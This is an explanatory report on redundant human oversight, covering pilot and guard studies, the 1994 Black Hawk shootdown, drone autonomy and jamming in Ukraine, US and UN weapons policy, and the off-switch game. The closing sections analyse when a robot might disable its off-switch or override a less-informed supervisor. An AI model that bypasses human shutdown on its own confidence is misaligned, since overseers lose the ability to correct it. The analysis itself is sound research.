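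Feeling responsible may affect people's behaviour more than merely knowing that they are responsible. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights. Making some of them formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and it may just mean that careful pilots feel more accountable.

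### Checking after a robot

The first checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students spent about 90 minutes looking for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone. Others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly marked the defects, though its inspection was staged. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, then left out five of the last 24 defects.

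People checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while people working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered about the same area of each board, spent about the same time on it and said they had tried hard. The researchers suggest that people working with the robot looked at the boards without giving them their full attention. If so, a manager could not detect the problem by recording where a supervisor looked or for how long.

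By the time the robot made its first mistake, its partners had also inspected 240 boards without finding an unmarked defect, whereas people working alone had been finding defects throughout. The groups had therefore learned to expect different things, which could explain the result even if nobody was loafing. People and the robot also did well together overall. If people left the robot's 19 correct marks in place, they and the robot found about 22 of the last 24 defects, while a person working alone typically found about 19 in each quarter of the session.

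Evidence from similar experiments is mixed. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, people who rechecked the quality of chemical products checked less as they learned that the first inspector was almost always right. But in 2020, Onnasch and Panayotidis found no drop in performance when people filled gift bags alongside a robot. *Idle Minds*, a more recent set of experiments, found that an AI teammate's effect on social loafing varied with the conditions.

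No one appears to have published a large replication with professional crews. Most participants were students who worked for a couple of hours at most, so the experiments show that loafing can happen, but not how common it is in control rooms. Real supervisors have more at stake, but they also have many more uneventful hours to learn that their partner rarely makes a mistake.

### Two fighters and a radar aircraft

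Redundancy failed, with fatal results, over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994. Two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were supporting Operation Provide Comfort, which protected the region's Kurdish population. Two US Air Force F-15 fighters were patrolling the same area, and an AWACS radar aircraft was over Turkey to warn and control the operation's aircraft, including the helicopters. The fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard, according to testimony by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. All the aircraft had crews, so the case is about people checking one another rather than autonomous machines.

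One of several intended safeguards was that the second fighter pilot would confirm the helicopters' identity independently of the first. But according to *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004), the second pilot could not get a clear view and said only that there were two helicopters. Each pilot then assumed that the other had identified them correctly. A report of "two helicopters" was equally likely whether the helicopters were American or Iraqi, so it should not have changed the first pilot's belief about which they were.

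Rank may have made the pilots more willing to trust each other. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the lead pilot was a captain and the second pilot was a lieutenant colonel who commanded a fighter squadron. The captain could expect a senior officer to voice any doubt, while the lieutenant colonel may have taken the captain's confidence as a sign that the captain had a better view.

The radar crew could have corrected both pilots, but its controllers did not warn them that the helicopters were American, according to a New York Times report quoted in *1994 — April 14, Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks*. The National Interest attributes part of this failure to the operation's flight orders, which contained no detailed information about the helicopters, so the controller passed none on and the fighter pilots did not know that a friendly flight was in the area. The omission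 from the orders was a common-cause failure because it weakened two safeguards.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), the organisational researcher Scott Snook explains the radar crew's silence partly by diffusion of responsibility. Several people on board could have intervened, but it was unclear who was responsible for doing so. Snook also describes "practical drift," in which units gradually depart from written procedures to suit their own work. Each unit's shortcuts can seem harmless as long as other units still follow the rules that would catch a mistake.

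One officer was court-martialed and acquitted, another received a letter of reprimand, and nine others received lesser administrative letters, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998).

### The supervisor's advice

The extra overseers in the Black Hawk case did too little, but a supervisor can also do too much, as in the crash of a Reaper on 3 September 2023. The Reaper was remotely piloted and made no judgements about its mission, so the lesson is about its crew. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* summarises the investigation.

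An Air National Guard crew in Ohio was flying the Reaper back from a mission in the Middle East to its launch and recovery crew in Africa when the aircraft's starter-generator failed. The inexperienced pilot identified the fault correctly. A second power source was still running the equipment needed for flight, and batteries could run the satellite link for a while. Even after the link failed, the aircraft could have reached the launch and recovery crew if the mission crew had set its contingency plan to send it there.

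The pilot did not follow the checklist properly and calculated the remaining flying time as if both power sources had failed. The operations supervisor, who was qualified to evaluate other pilots, then told the pilot to reset the generator. Crews are supposed to reset it only if they cannot otherwise recover the aircraft, so the instruction made the fault seem worse than it was.

The crew decided to crash-land at a forward base. The supervisor had the pilot climb and lower the landing gear, which slowed the aircraft and made the base harder to reach on the remaining power. The crew then chose to ditch near a US vessel and left the aircraft circling over the water. When the battery ran out, the crew lost its link, and the $26.1 million aircraft circled for more than two hours until it ran out of fuel.

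According to the investigators, the supervisor was also "the only voice" to the launch and recovery crew and the air operations centre. Nobody there could easily find out that the pilot's original diagnosis was correct. Because the supervisor was both the checker and a relay, a mistaken belief about the fault could affect the crew's decisions and the help others might have offered.

The crew might have lost the aircraft even without the supervisor, since the pilot had made several mistakes on their own. But the supervisor had the experience to correct them, and only needed to make sure the pilot completed the checklist. The supervisor's extra instructions added to the workload of a pilot who was already struggling.

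### Sagan's argument against more guards

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made a general argument that redundancy can backfire. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that extra guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons.

Extra guards and backups can make a system less safe for three reasons. First, an additional component can destroy the whole system. A spare aircraft engine helps if another one stops, but it could also catch fire. Likewise, an extra guard could be working for the attackers. If each guard had a 1% chance of being an infiltrator, the chance of having at least one would be about 10% with ten guards and 18% with twenty. Second, guards may make less effort when they have more colleagues, as in the experiments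 on social loafing. Third, people may overcompensate, taking bigger risks because the backups make them feel safe.

In Sagan's illustration of reduced effort, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on this assumption. Bunn multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for every additional colleague instead. The chance that at least one guard succeeds then comes out as follows:

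| Guards | Subtract 15 points per extra guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in every version, so even Sagan's numbers are not evidence against adding a second overseer. The versions differ on the fifth and sixth guards, and Bunn found no public data that could settle the matter. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible because so many facilities employ large numbers of guards, which suggests that experienced managers do not expect effectiveness to collapse. But attacks on nuclear sites are very rare, so those managers have had little chance to find out if they are wrong.

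Extra people can also make each person more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, so a larger force might be more willing to fight. A larger force could also apply a two-person rule, under which nobody is alone with something critical, to protect against both traitors and honest mistakes.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Security fell when managers kept hiring guards without increasing their own capacity to supervise them, because this made infiltration easier. Reduced effort wasted resources and worsened the effect of infiltration. Overcompensation by itself did not reverse the benefit of more guards, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. Because the simulation assumes Sagan's mechanisms, it can show what they would lead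 to, but not how strong they are at real facilities.

### Why it works on aircraft carriers

Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations," which do dangerous work with few serious accidents, view redundancy more favourably. Their best-known examples include American air traffic control and aircraft carriers. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops aircraft as they land, and a senior officer oversees them. The researchers consider this kind of duplication one reason for these organisations' good records.

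Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that redundancy can work in air traffic control and on aircraft carriers, but doubt that the lesson applies to more complex systems. Air traffic control keeps aircraft well apart, so controllers usually have time to correct a mistake. The carrier studies took place in peacetime, when crews could delay a landing in bad weather. Both organisations also understood their equipment very well.

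Redundancy protects best against the random failure of one part. It is much less useful against a mistake that affects every part, or a design that nobody fully understands. In the 1980s, a three-engined Lockheed airliner lost oil pressure in all its engines because mechanics had fitted plugs to each one without the O-ring seals. The space shuttle Challenger had a second O-ring behind the first, which helped persuade managers that it was safe to launch in cold weather, but both seals failed. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

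*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) argues that an earlier article in the same journal exaggerated the dangers of redundancy, and Ghaffarzadegan identifies the paper as a reply to Sagan. Yellman also separates two kinds of related failure that call for different remedies. In a cascading failure, one part's failure causes the next, as in the 2006 Nogales crash, when the stopped engine led the aircraft to shut down its satellite link. A separate power supply for the backup would help in that case. In the other kind, parts fail from a common external cause, as the airliner's engines did. Having different mechanics work on each engine might have helped there, but extra power would not.

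Carriers are therefore good evidence that redundancy can work when people understand the system and have time to correct mistakes. Remote aircraft crews often lack both advantages, because they cannot pause a Reaper in flight and a fault in one part can disable another in ways they do not expect. The high-reliability studies also chose organisations for their success. To know how much redundancy contributed, researchers would need to compare them with organisations that had just as many backups but worse records.

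### When is a backup worth having?

A second overseer needs a sensor or source other than the first overseer's. Otherwise the two may only repeat one report to each other, as the gunship crew and the ground commander did in Kunduz. The second overseer should also write down their conclusion before hearing the first's.

An organisation can measure how independent its checkers are by planting faults and counting how many both miss. Suppose it plants 1,000 faults and two checkers each miss 100. If their misses are independent, both should miss about ten of the same faults. If half of each checker's misses come from a cause that affects both, that number should be about 53. The test works only if the planted faults resemble real ones and the checkers cannot tell they are being tested.

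The second person also needs a distinct duty, such as comparing a target's coordinates with a list of protected sites. If the instruction is only to "help to monitor the aircraft", each person may assume the other is watching a particular gauge. Recording each person's checks should help keep up their effort, as Cymek's 2018 experiments suggest.

A narrow duty also limits the harm a mistaken checker can do. According to Dulac and colleagues, even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing, but junior sailors cannot order a dangerous one to go ahead. The supervisor in 2023 had much wider influence and used it to change the aircraft's height and configuration. The power only to stop an action is safest when there is a safe alternative, such as another attempt at landing. It is less suitable for an aircraft with a failing battery, whose crew must quickly choose a new plan.

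Finally, the backup has to be able to act in time, and somebody has to test that it can. In 2017, the landing crew had powered down the modem that the mission crew needed to take back control of the aircraft. In 2015, the crew that had handed over control regained it too late to save the aircraft.

An unused backup can also fail without anyone noticing. If a spare link has a 1% chance of breaking each day and nobody tests it, the chance that it still works after 100 days is 37%. If someone tests it every week and makes any necessary repairs, that chance never falls below about 93%. People need practice too, ideally in exercises where the second person has to stop the first or take over. Switching to a spare control station is also a handover, so crews should practise it on the ground first.

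## Does approval given before the link fails count as human control?

A spare link is little help if an enemy can block both. In Ukraine, Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other's drones by transmitting radio noise on the frequencies that carry commands and pictures. Most attack drones there still have a remote pilot, who steers using video from the drone's camera. Jamming tends to cut the pilot off just before the attack, because radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If the pilot is ten kilometres from the target and a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter is beside the target, the drone receives both signals equally strongly at the halfway point. One kilometre from the target, it receives the jamming 81 times as strongly as the pilot's commands.

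A pilot who expects to lose the link has to make the main decision earlier, by choosing what the drone may attack without them. With a working link, they could watch the target, reconsider and steer away until the last moment. The stored instructions resemble an aircraft's contingency plan, but they end in an attack.

Armies also want to reduce their need for pilots near the front. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that drone pilots have become prime targets. One Ukrainian brigade said it had lost up to 70% of its operators in a week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief.

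### Keeping the link or doing without it

One answer to jamming is an airborne relay, a second drone that circles high up and passes commands and pictures between the pilot and the attack drone. Height helps because these links need a fairly clear line of sight. On flat ground, a pilot with a four-metre antenna would lose contact with a drone one metre off the ground at about 12 kilometres, and trees and hills usually shorten that distance. A relay 400 metres up could have a line of sight to the same drone from more than 80 kilometres away.

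A relay can also be closer to the attack drone than the pilot is. In the example above, an equally powerful relay three kilometres from the drone would make the commands nine times as strong, though the jamming would still be nine times stronger than the relayed commands. The pilot keeps full control while the relay works, but the unit has to fly and protect another aircraft, and loses the link if the enemy shoots that aircraft down.

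A fibre-optic cable carries commands and pictures between pilot and drone without radio. The drone unwinds the cable from a spool in flight. Radio jammers cannot affect the signal, and the enemy has no transmission to trace. The pilot can watch and steer until impact, even if the drone drops behind a building. But the drone can go no further than its cable, and it has to carry the spool instead of more explosives or a larger battery. If the cable snags and breaks, the pilot loses control.

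The third answer is to let the drone finish alone. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and onboard software follows it and steers the drone into it. In Salon in September 2026, Amy McAuliffe, a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, described a Ukrainian module that does this over the last 500 metres. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that such software recognises targets in combat at an average range of one kilometre, and at two kilometres in the best conditions. It also reports that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed.

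After the link fails, onboard guidance keeps the drone heading for the target the pilot chose, but the pilot can no longer change that choice. At 25 metres per second, a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds and two kilometres in 80. Someone could walk into the target area in that time, and the pilot might be unable to see them or turn the drone away.

A crewed aircraft flying near the machine could also act as its control station, since the shorter link is harder to jam. In October 2025 an F-22 fighter pilot used a cockpit tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet, over a test range in Nevada, according to the jet's manufacturer, General Atomics. But fighter pilots are already flying their own aircraft, so they may have little attention for another. If a ground station can also command the uncrewed jet, the pilot and the ground crew need a clear handover procedure, just as two ground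 crews do.

### Who chose the target?

News reports often call all these weapons "autonomous," but the person's part in the attack varies a great deal:

| The person chooses | The machine chooses | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular target | How to reach it | A Ukrainian drone attacks a probable tank after losing its link, November 2025 | A plausible account of a common technique |
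| A place | What to hit there | A Russian drone attacks a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Detailed, but mostly from Ukrainian officials |
| At most, an area and a type of target | The target itself | Russia's V2U drone, from early 2025 | Good on the drone's design, weak on particular attacks |

In the November 2025 attack McAuliffe describes, a person selected the target and the drone guided itself through the final stage after its communications failed. The target was only "a probable Russian tank." If the pilot was wrong, nobody could correct the mistake after the link failed.

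Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, worked similarly. According to Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026), operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust course after losing the signal and could also identify and prioritise targets themselves. A weapon may therefore be able to do more than its operators let it do.

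The petrol station attack on 6 July 2026 killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. According to Kramer's account, which is based on Ukrainian investigators, commanders and drone experts, people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Its software then picked an exact target, most likely propane tanks that it had been trained to recognise. The drone hit a wall and exploded.

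Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the evidence from the same investigation. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas, and the group of about six flying together transmitted no radio signals. The computer in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said it contained terrain pictures for navigation and code showing which objects the drone would attack.

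Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna does not show that a drone picked its own target, because the drone might have been following a programmed route. The terrain pictures have the same weakness. The code would be much better evidence, but only the Ukrainian side has described it. The New York Times saw the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the computer in the photographs was its product, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's report. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, said that if the findings hold up, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

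Even if every detail is correct, autonomy only partly explains the deaths. Somebody in the Russian forces chose a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been deliberately targeting pumps and propane tanks, so a remote pilot with a perfect picture might have carried out the same attack. McAuliffe describes the drone as having a "less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting" than the V2U's, which seems fairer than the headlines about a drone "guided entirely" by AI.

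The V2U is an attack drone that Russia began using in early 2025. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that it navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, which makes it less dependent on satellite navigation. McAuliffe reports that Ukrainian analysts found a small Nvidia computer for AI software in recovered V2Us, and that versions from late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest a remote pilot. This is good evidence that the V2U can fly and attack without a link, but weaker evidence about how Russia uses it, since crews could still give it a specific target before launch.

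Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been removed as Ukraine's defence minister, made a similar claim about his own country in July 2026. He said a drone with no radio connection had chosen its own targets in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea. He gave no date for the strikes and said Ukraine was not mass-producing the drone. A former minister would know about such strikes, but could also have reasons to advertise the technology.

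Some weapons fall between these arrangements. In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) reports on a Swedish drone that relied on a map drawn by a person. That person's degree of control would depend on whether the map covered a single field or a whole district.

Most drones in the war do much less than this. According to The Cipher Brief, full autonomy is still rare, and militaries mainly use automation to fly through jamming and guide the last part of an attack. McAuliffe finds no reliable figures but thinks drones with AI functions are only a small share of the millions that the two sides have used. Bondar said at a webinar covered by Defense Daily that technology for flying drones with little or no human intervention had not yet fulfilled its promise. For most operators, the immediate question is therefore about approving one visible target shortly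 before impact.

### What does US policy require?

The US rules, in Directive 3000.09, distinguish autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which can engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A drone that finishes an attack on a tank its operator selected is semi-autonomous by this definition, even if it has lost its link.

The original version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) covered "degraded or lost communications." It required designers to ensure that, if the link was lost, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected.

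The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. If jamming blocks that input, the weapon has to stop.

The directive allows autonomous weapons, but most of them need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The main exceptions are defensive systems that fire at objects such as incoming missiles while an operator supervises. A drone that normally attacks marked targets but searches for its own when it loses the link would have an autonomous mode, so it would need this approval.

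The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve each target. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and experts often cite a nonexistent US requirement for a human in the loop. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation. This flexibility lets one rule cover both missile defence and long-range drones, but it makes it hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that a weapon breaks the rule. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 version for leaving key terms ambiguous and for still allowing the senior reviews to be waived.

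The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and called for yearly reviews. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to be public. Senator Ruben Gallego had warned that a rushed rewrite could weaken requirements that weapons stay within a set area and that people can stop them, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

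NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April without an announcement, that presents "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" as a future development. The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Monitoring requires a downlink, so jamming could leave a supervised weapon with no human oversight.

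### Does control need a live connection?

Campaigners introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and no treaty defines it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility in which people control their actions if those actions respond to reasons and come from a process that the person has made their own. Their version has two conditions:

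1. **Tracking:** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
2. **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and must recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a radio link, so a weapon could meet both while nobody was in contact with it. It could also fail both while somebody was operating it. The account therefore gives some support to approval in advance, but the tracking condition is demanding. For example, a commander might approve an attack on a fuel tank only because nobody is near it. Software that recognises fuel tanks but not people will still attack if somebody arrives, so it doesn't track the commander's reason.

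Tracing is easier to satisfy when a person picks the target. If investigators find out who sent the drone to the petrol station, that person has little excuse, because attacking the station was the plan. Tracing is harder to satisfy if a commander sends a drone to look for military trucks and it hits a school bus. The commander may not have understood how the software could confuse the two, and the engineers may not have expected anyone to use it near a school.

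The account has its own difficulty because people in a chain can have different reasons. An engineer may want the drone to abort whenever there is uncertainty, while a commander wants it to continue. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions do not by themselves settle whose reasons the drone should follow.

The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Russia and Ukraine have ratified but the United States has not, requires people who plan and carry out attacks to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Lawyers disagree about how this second duty applies to a weapon that nobody can call back. Some say the duty lapses when cancelling is no longer possible, as it does for a shell in flight. Others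 say an army must not choose a weapon that makes the duty impossible to fulfil.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants new rules to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The restrictions, which the ICRC set out in 2021, include limits on the type of target, on how long and over what area the weapon operates, and on its use where civilians are present. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. A drone without an antenna could satisfy the limits on area and time, but not the requirement for supervision.

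Ukraine and Russia also disagree about this. Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of an attack, according to McAuliffe, whereas Russian officials emphasise being able to alter or deactivate a weapon or limit it in advance. A drone without an antenna can't be altered or deactivated remotely after takeoff, so only the limits set in advance still apply.

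### The case for deciding in advance

For centuries, people have used weapons that they could not recall. A gunner can't stop a shell after firing it, and many guided missiles home in on a target without further help. Tan gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radars as early as the early 1990s. Its users controlled it by deciding where to send it and relying on the fact that few things other than air defences give off that kind of radar signal.

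Tight limits on time and area can remove most of the opportunities for a mistake. A drone that has five minutes to search four square kilometres might still come across something unexpected. But one that has an hour to search 100 square kilometres has, other things being equal, 300 times as much opportunity to do so, because it covers 25 times the area for 12 times as long.

Limits on the type of target can matter just as much. Suppose software recognises 90% of military trucks and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for military ones. In a district with five military and 500 civilian trucks, it would pick out an average of 4.5 military trucks and five civilian ones, so more than half of its targets would be wrong. At a depot with five of each, only about one target in 90 would be wrong. A commander who chooses the depot over the district has made a real decision about the risk to civilians.

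Supporters can also point to the weapons an army might use instead. Some experts whom Kramer cites argue that weapons should be required to carry AI, since a shell or an unguided bomb falls with no check on what is below. If jamming rules out a drone that needs a pilot, an army may fire artillery at the same position. An autonomous drone with a camera could at least turn away if it did not find a tank there.

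A live picture doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The gunship crew at Kunduz watched a hospital for 68 minutes before firing on it. A person can also approve targets too fast to judge them. The Cipher Brief describes Avengers, a Ukrainian system that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for people to validate, or one every 50 seconds around the clock. By contrast, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can attack incoming drones without approval for each one. In a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than it prevented.

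### The case for judgement after launch

Critics reply that a shell is a poor comparison. It lands close to where the gunner aimed, usually within a minute or two. A commander who sends a drone to search for targets does not know what it will hit, where or when. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the ICRC draws the same contrast between an autonomous weapon and a bullet, whose path is predictable.

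In Tan's most useful example, aircraft spot a tank formation, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. The commander approved an attack on that formation. It is unclear whether the approval covers any tank the drones find nearby, since that tank may never have belonged to the formation. Tan also questions whether the commander would be responsible if the drones broke the laws of war.

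People approve an attack for a reason, and that reason can disappear. Soldiers may surrender, an ambulance may stop beside their vehicle, or the two sides may agree a ceasefire. A person who is watching can respond to events that nobody anticipated when setting the limits. Colonel Markus Reisner of the Austrian army makes this argument in 24ur's *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, saying that a remote pilot may hesitate or change course at the last moment, whereas an algorithm reacts to the pattern it has learned.

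People near a target also change the scene on purpose. 24ur reports that residents of Zaporizhzhia have started covering gas tanks with slanting plastic sheets to confuse the drones' cameras. If that works, a drone may keep searching and find something else that resembles a gas tank, unless its limits stop it.

### How quickly does the scene change?

Much of the disagreement is about how likely the situation is to change between the last human look and the impact. Suppose that people arrive at random, on average every two minutes at a petrol station and every ten hours at a remote radar. The chance that at least one person arrives in the meantime would be:

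| Time since a person last looked | Petrol station | Remote radar |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 15% | 0.06% |
| 80 seconds | 49% | 0.2% |
| 20 minutes | Almost 100% | 3% |
| 2 hours | Almost 100% | 18% |

The rates are invented, but they show why neither side can settle the argument for every case. A 20-minute gap matters much more at the petrol station than at the radar. Even the 20 seconds that a drone takes to fly its last 500 metres may be too long in a busy place. A commander could reduce the risk by approving the attack later, or by choosing a target or time of day with fewer people around.

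The two sides also differ on what the machine would detect on its own. Software that reliably recognised people and aborted would make the changes in the table much less dangerous, but it would help little in a surrender or ceasefire. Militaries could use staged tests, including some with disguised targets, to measure how often their software aborts correctly. No such results are public for the V2U or its Ukrainian counterparts.

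Researchers could test whether a live supervisor would have done any better. They could show operators recorded attacks in which something changes after approval, using the delayed and broken pictures operators would really have, and count how often they call off the attack in time. Requiring a link would add little protection if operators rarely did so, but if they often did, an army that chose a drone it could not control over one with a fibre-optic cable would have given up a useful safeguard.

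Prior approval is a reasonable form of control when a person has identified a specific target, the final stretch without a link is short, and few civilians could enter the area. It is also defensible for targets as distinctive as a military radar or an incoming drone. It is much less convincing when software searches for common objects, such as trucks, over a wide area and a long period, because the commander has approved only the search and nobody has judged the resulting attack.

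### Where did the UN talks stand in late 2026?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, governments agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument" whose legal status they will decide later. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate," and the ICRC said states had missed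 an opportunity.

The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules, and around 100 countries supported such rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Ukraine, which is itself testing autonomous weapons, was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in the 1990s, but it would not bind countries that refused to join.

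The draft rules had already become weaker before the conference. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian delegates got negotiators to remove requirements that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably," along with a rule that a person must verify any target selected by AI before a strike. Under the verification rule, a drone that had lost its link could still have finished an attack on a target its pilot had marked, but it could not have attacked one it found afterwards.

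## When should a machine defer to a supervisor who sees less than it does?

A drone close to its target may have a better view than the person who launched it, and software that has read every file in a project has information its manager lacks. If the supervisor wants to stop an action that would have turned out well, obeying makes the result worse. Researchers study this problem with small mathematical games, in which a machine "knows" something if its choice can depend on it. The games concern machines that choose their own actions, so they have little bearing on remotely piloted aircraft such as the Reaper.

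### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagined a robot that is considering one action and a person who can switch it off. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling the switch.
2. It can switch itself off.
3. It can announce the action and wait. The person then allows the action or switches the robot off.

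Let U be the action's value to the person, with switching off worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but has only a probability distribution over U. The person knows U exactly.

Acting at once is worth the average of U, the action's value to the person, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits, a rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, which is never less than the value of acting or switching off. If U is equally likely to be +4 or −6, acting is worth −1 on average and waiting is worth 2.

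Even a confident robot should wait for such a person. If the chance of +4 is 99%, acting is worth 3.90 and waiting 3.96. But this advantage is so small that if the person wrongly stopped 2% of good actions, waiting would be worth only 3.88 and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the child switch it off.

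The incentive to wait therefore depends on the robot being uncertain and the person being competent. Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing useful actions. The result also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about U from that source and then decide for itself.

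### A supervisor who cannot tell the difference

The person in that game has all the relevant information. Suppose instead that a maintenance robot proposes to restart a pump. Restarting is worth +4 if the pipe is sound and −6 if it is cracked. The two cases are equally likely and look the same on the supervisor's screen. The supervisor expects restarting to be worth −1 on average, so they stop the robot every time and get 0.

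A robot that can detect cracks and shares the supervisor's goal would do better to restart the pump whenever the pipe is sound. The pipe is sound half the time, and restarting the pump is then worth 4, so always deferring to the supervisor loses an average of 2 per occasion.

Now suppose that the robot misjudges the pipe with probability *e*, whichever state it is in. When it judges the pipe sound, restarting is worth

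4 × (1 − *e*) − 6 × *e* = 4 − 10*e*

The expected gain from a restart is positive only if the robot's error rate, *e*, is below 0.4. A robot that estimated its error rate at 0.1 would expect to gain 3 from each restart. If the true rate were 0.5, it would lose 1 per restart on average.

The calculation gives no assurance about a robot with a different goal. If its training rewarded every restart equally, it would restart the pump whether or not the pipe was cracked, and the supervisor would lose 1 on average. A better crack detector would not help, because the robot would not use it to decide whether to restart the pump.

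### When a request carries information

The obvious remedy is for the machine to send the supervisor its sensor reading. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proved that this works if the machine can communicate everything it observes. The person then knows at least as much as the machine, so the machine loses nothing by always waiting. Conversely, a machine that already knows everything the person knows never needs to wait.

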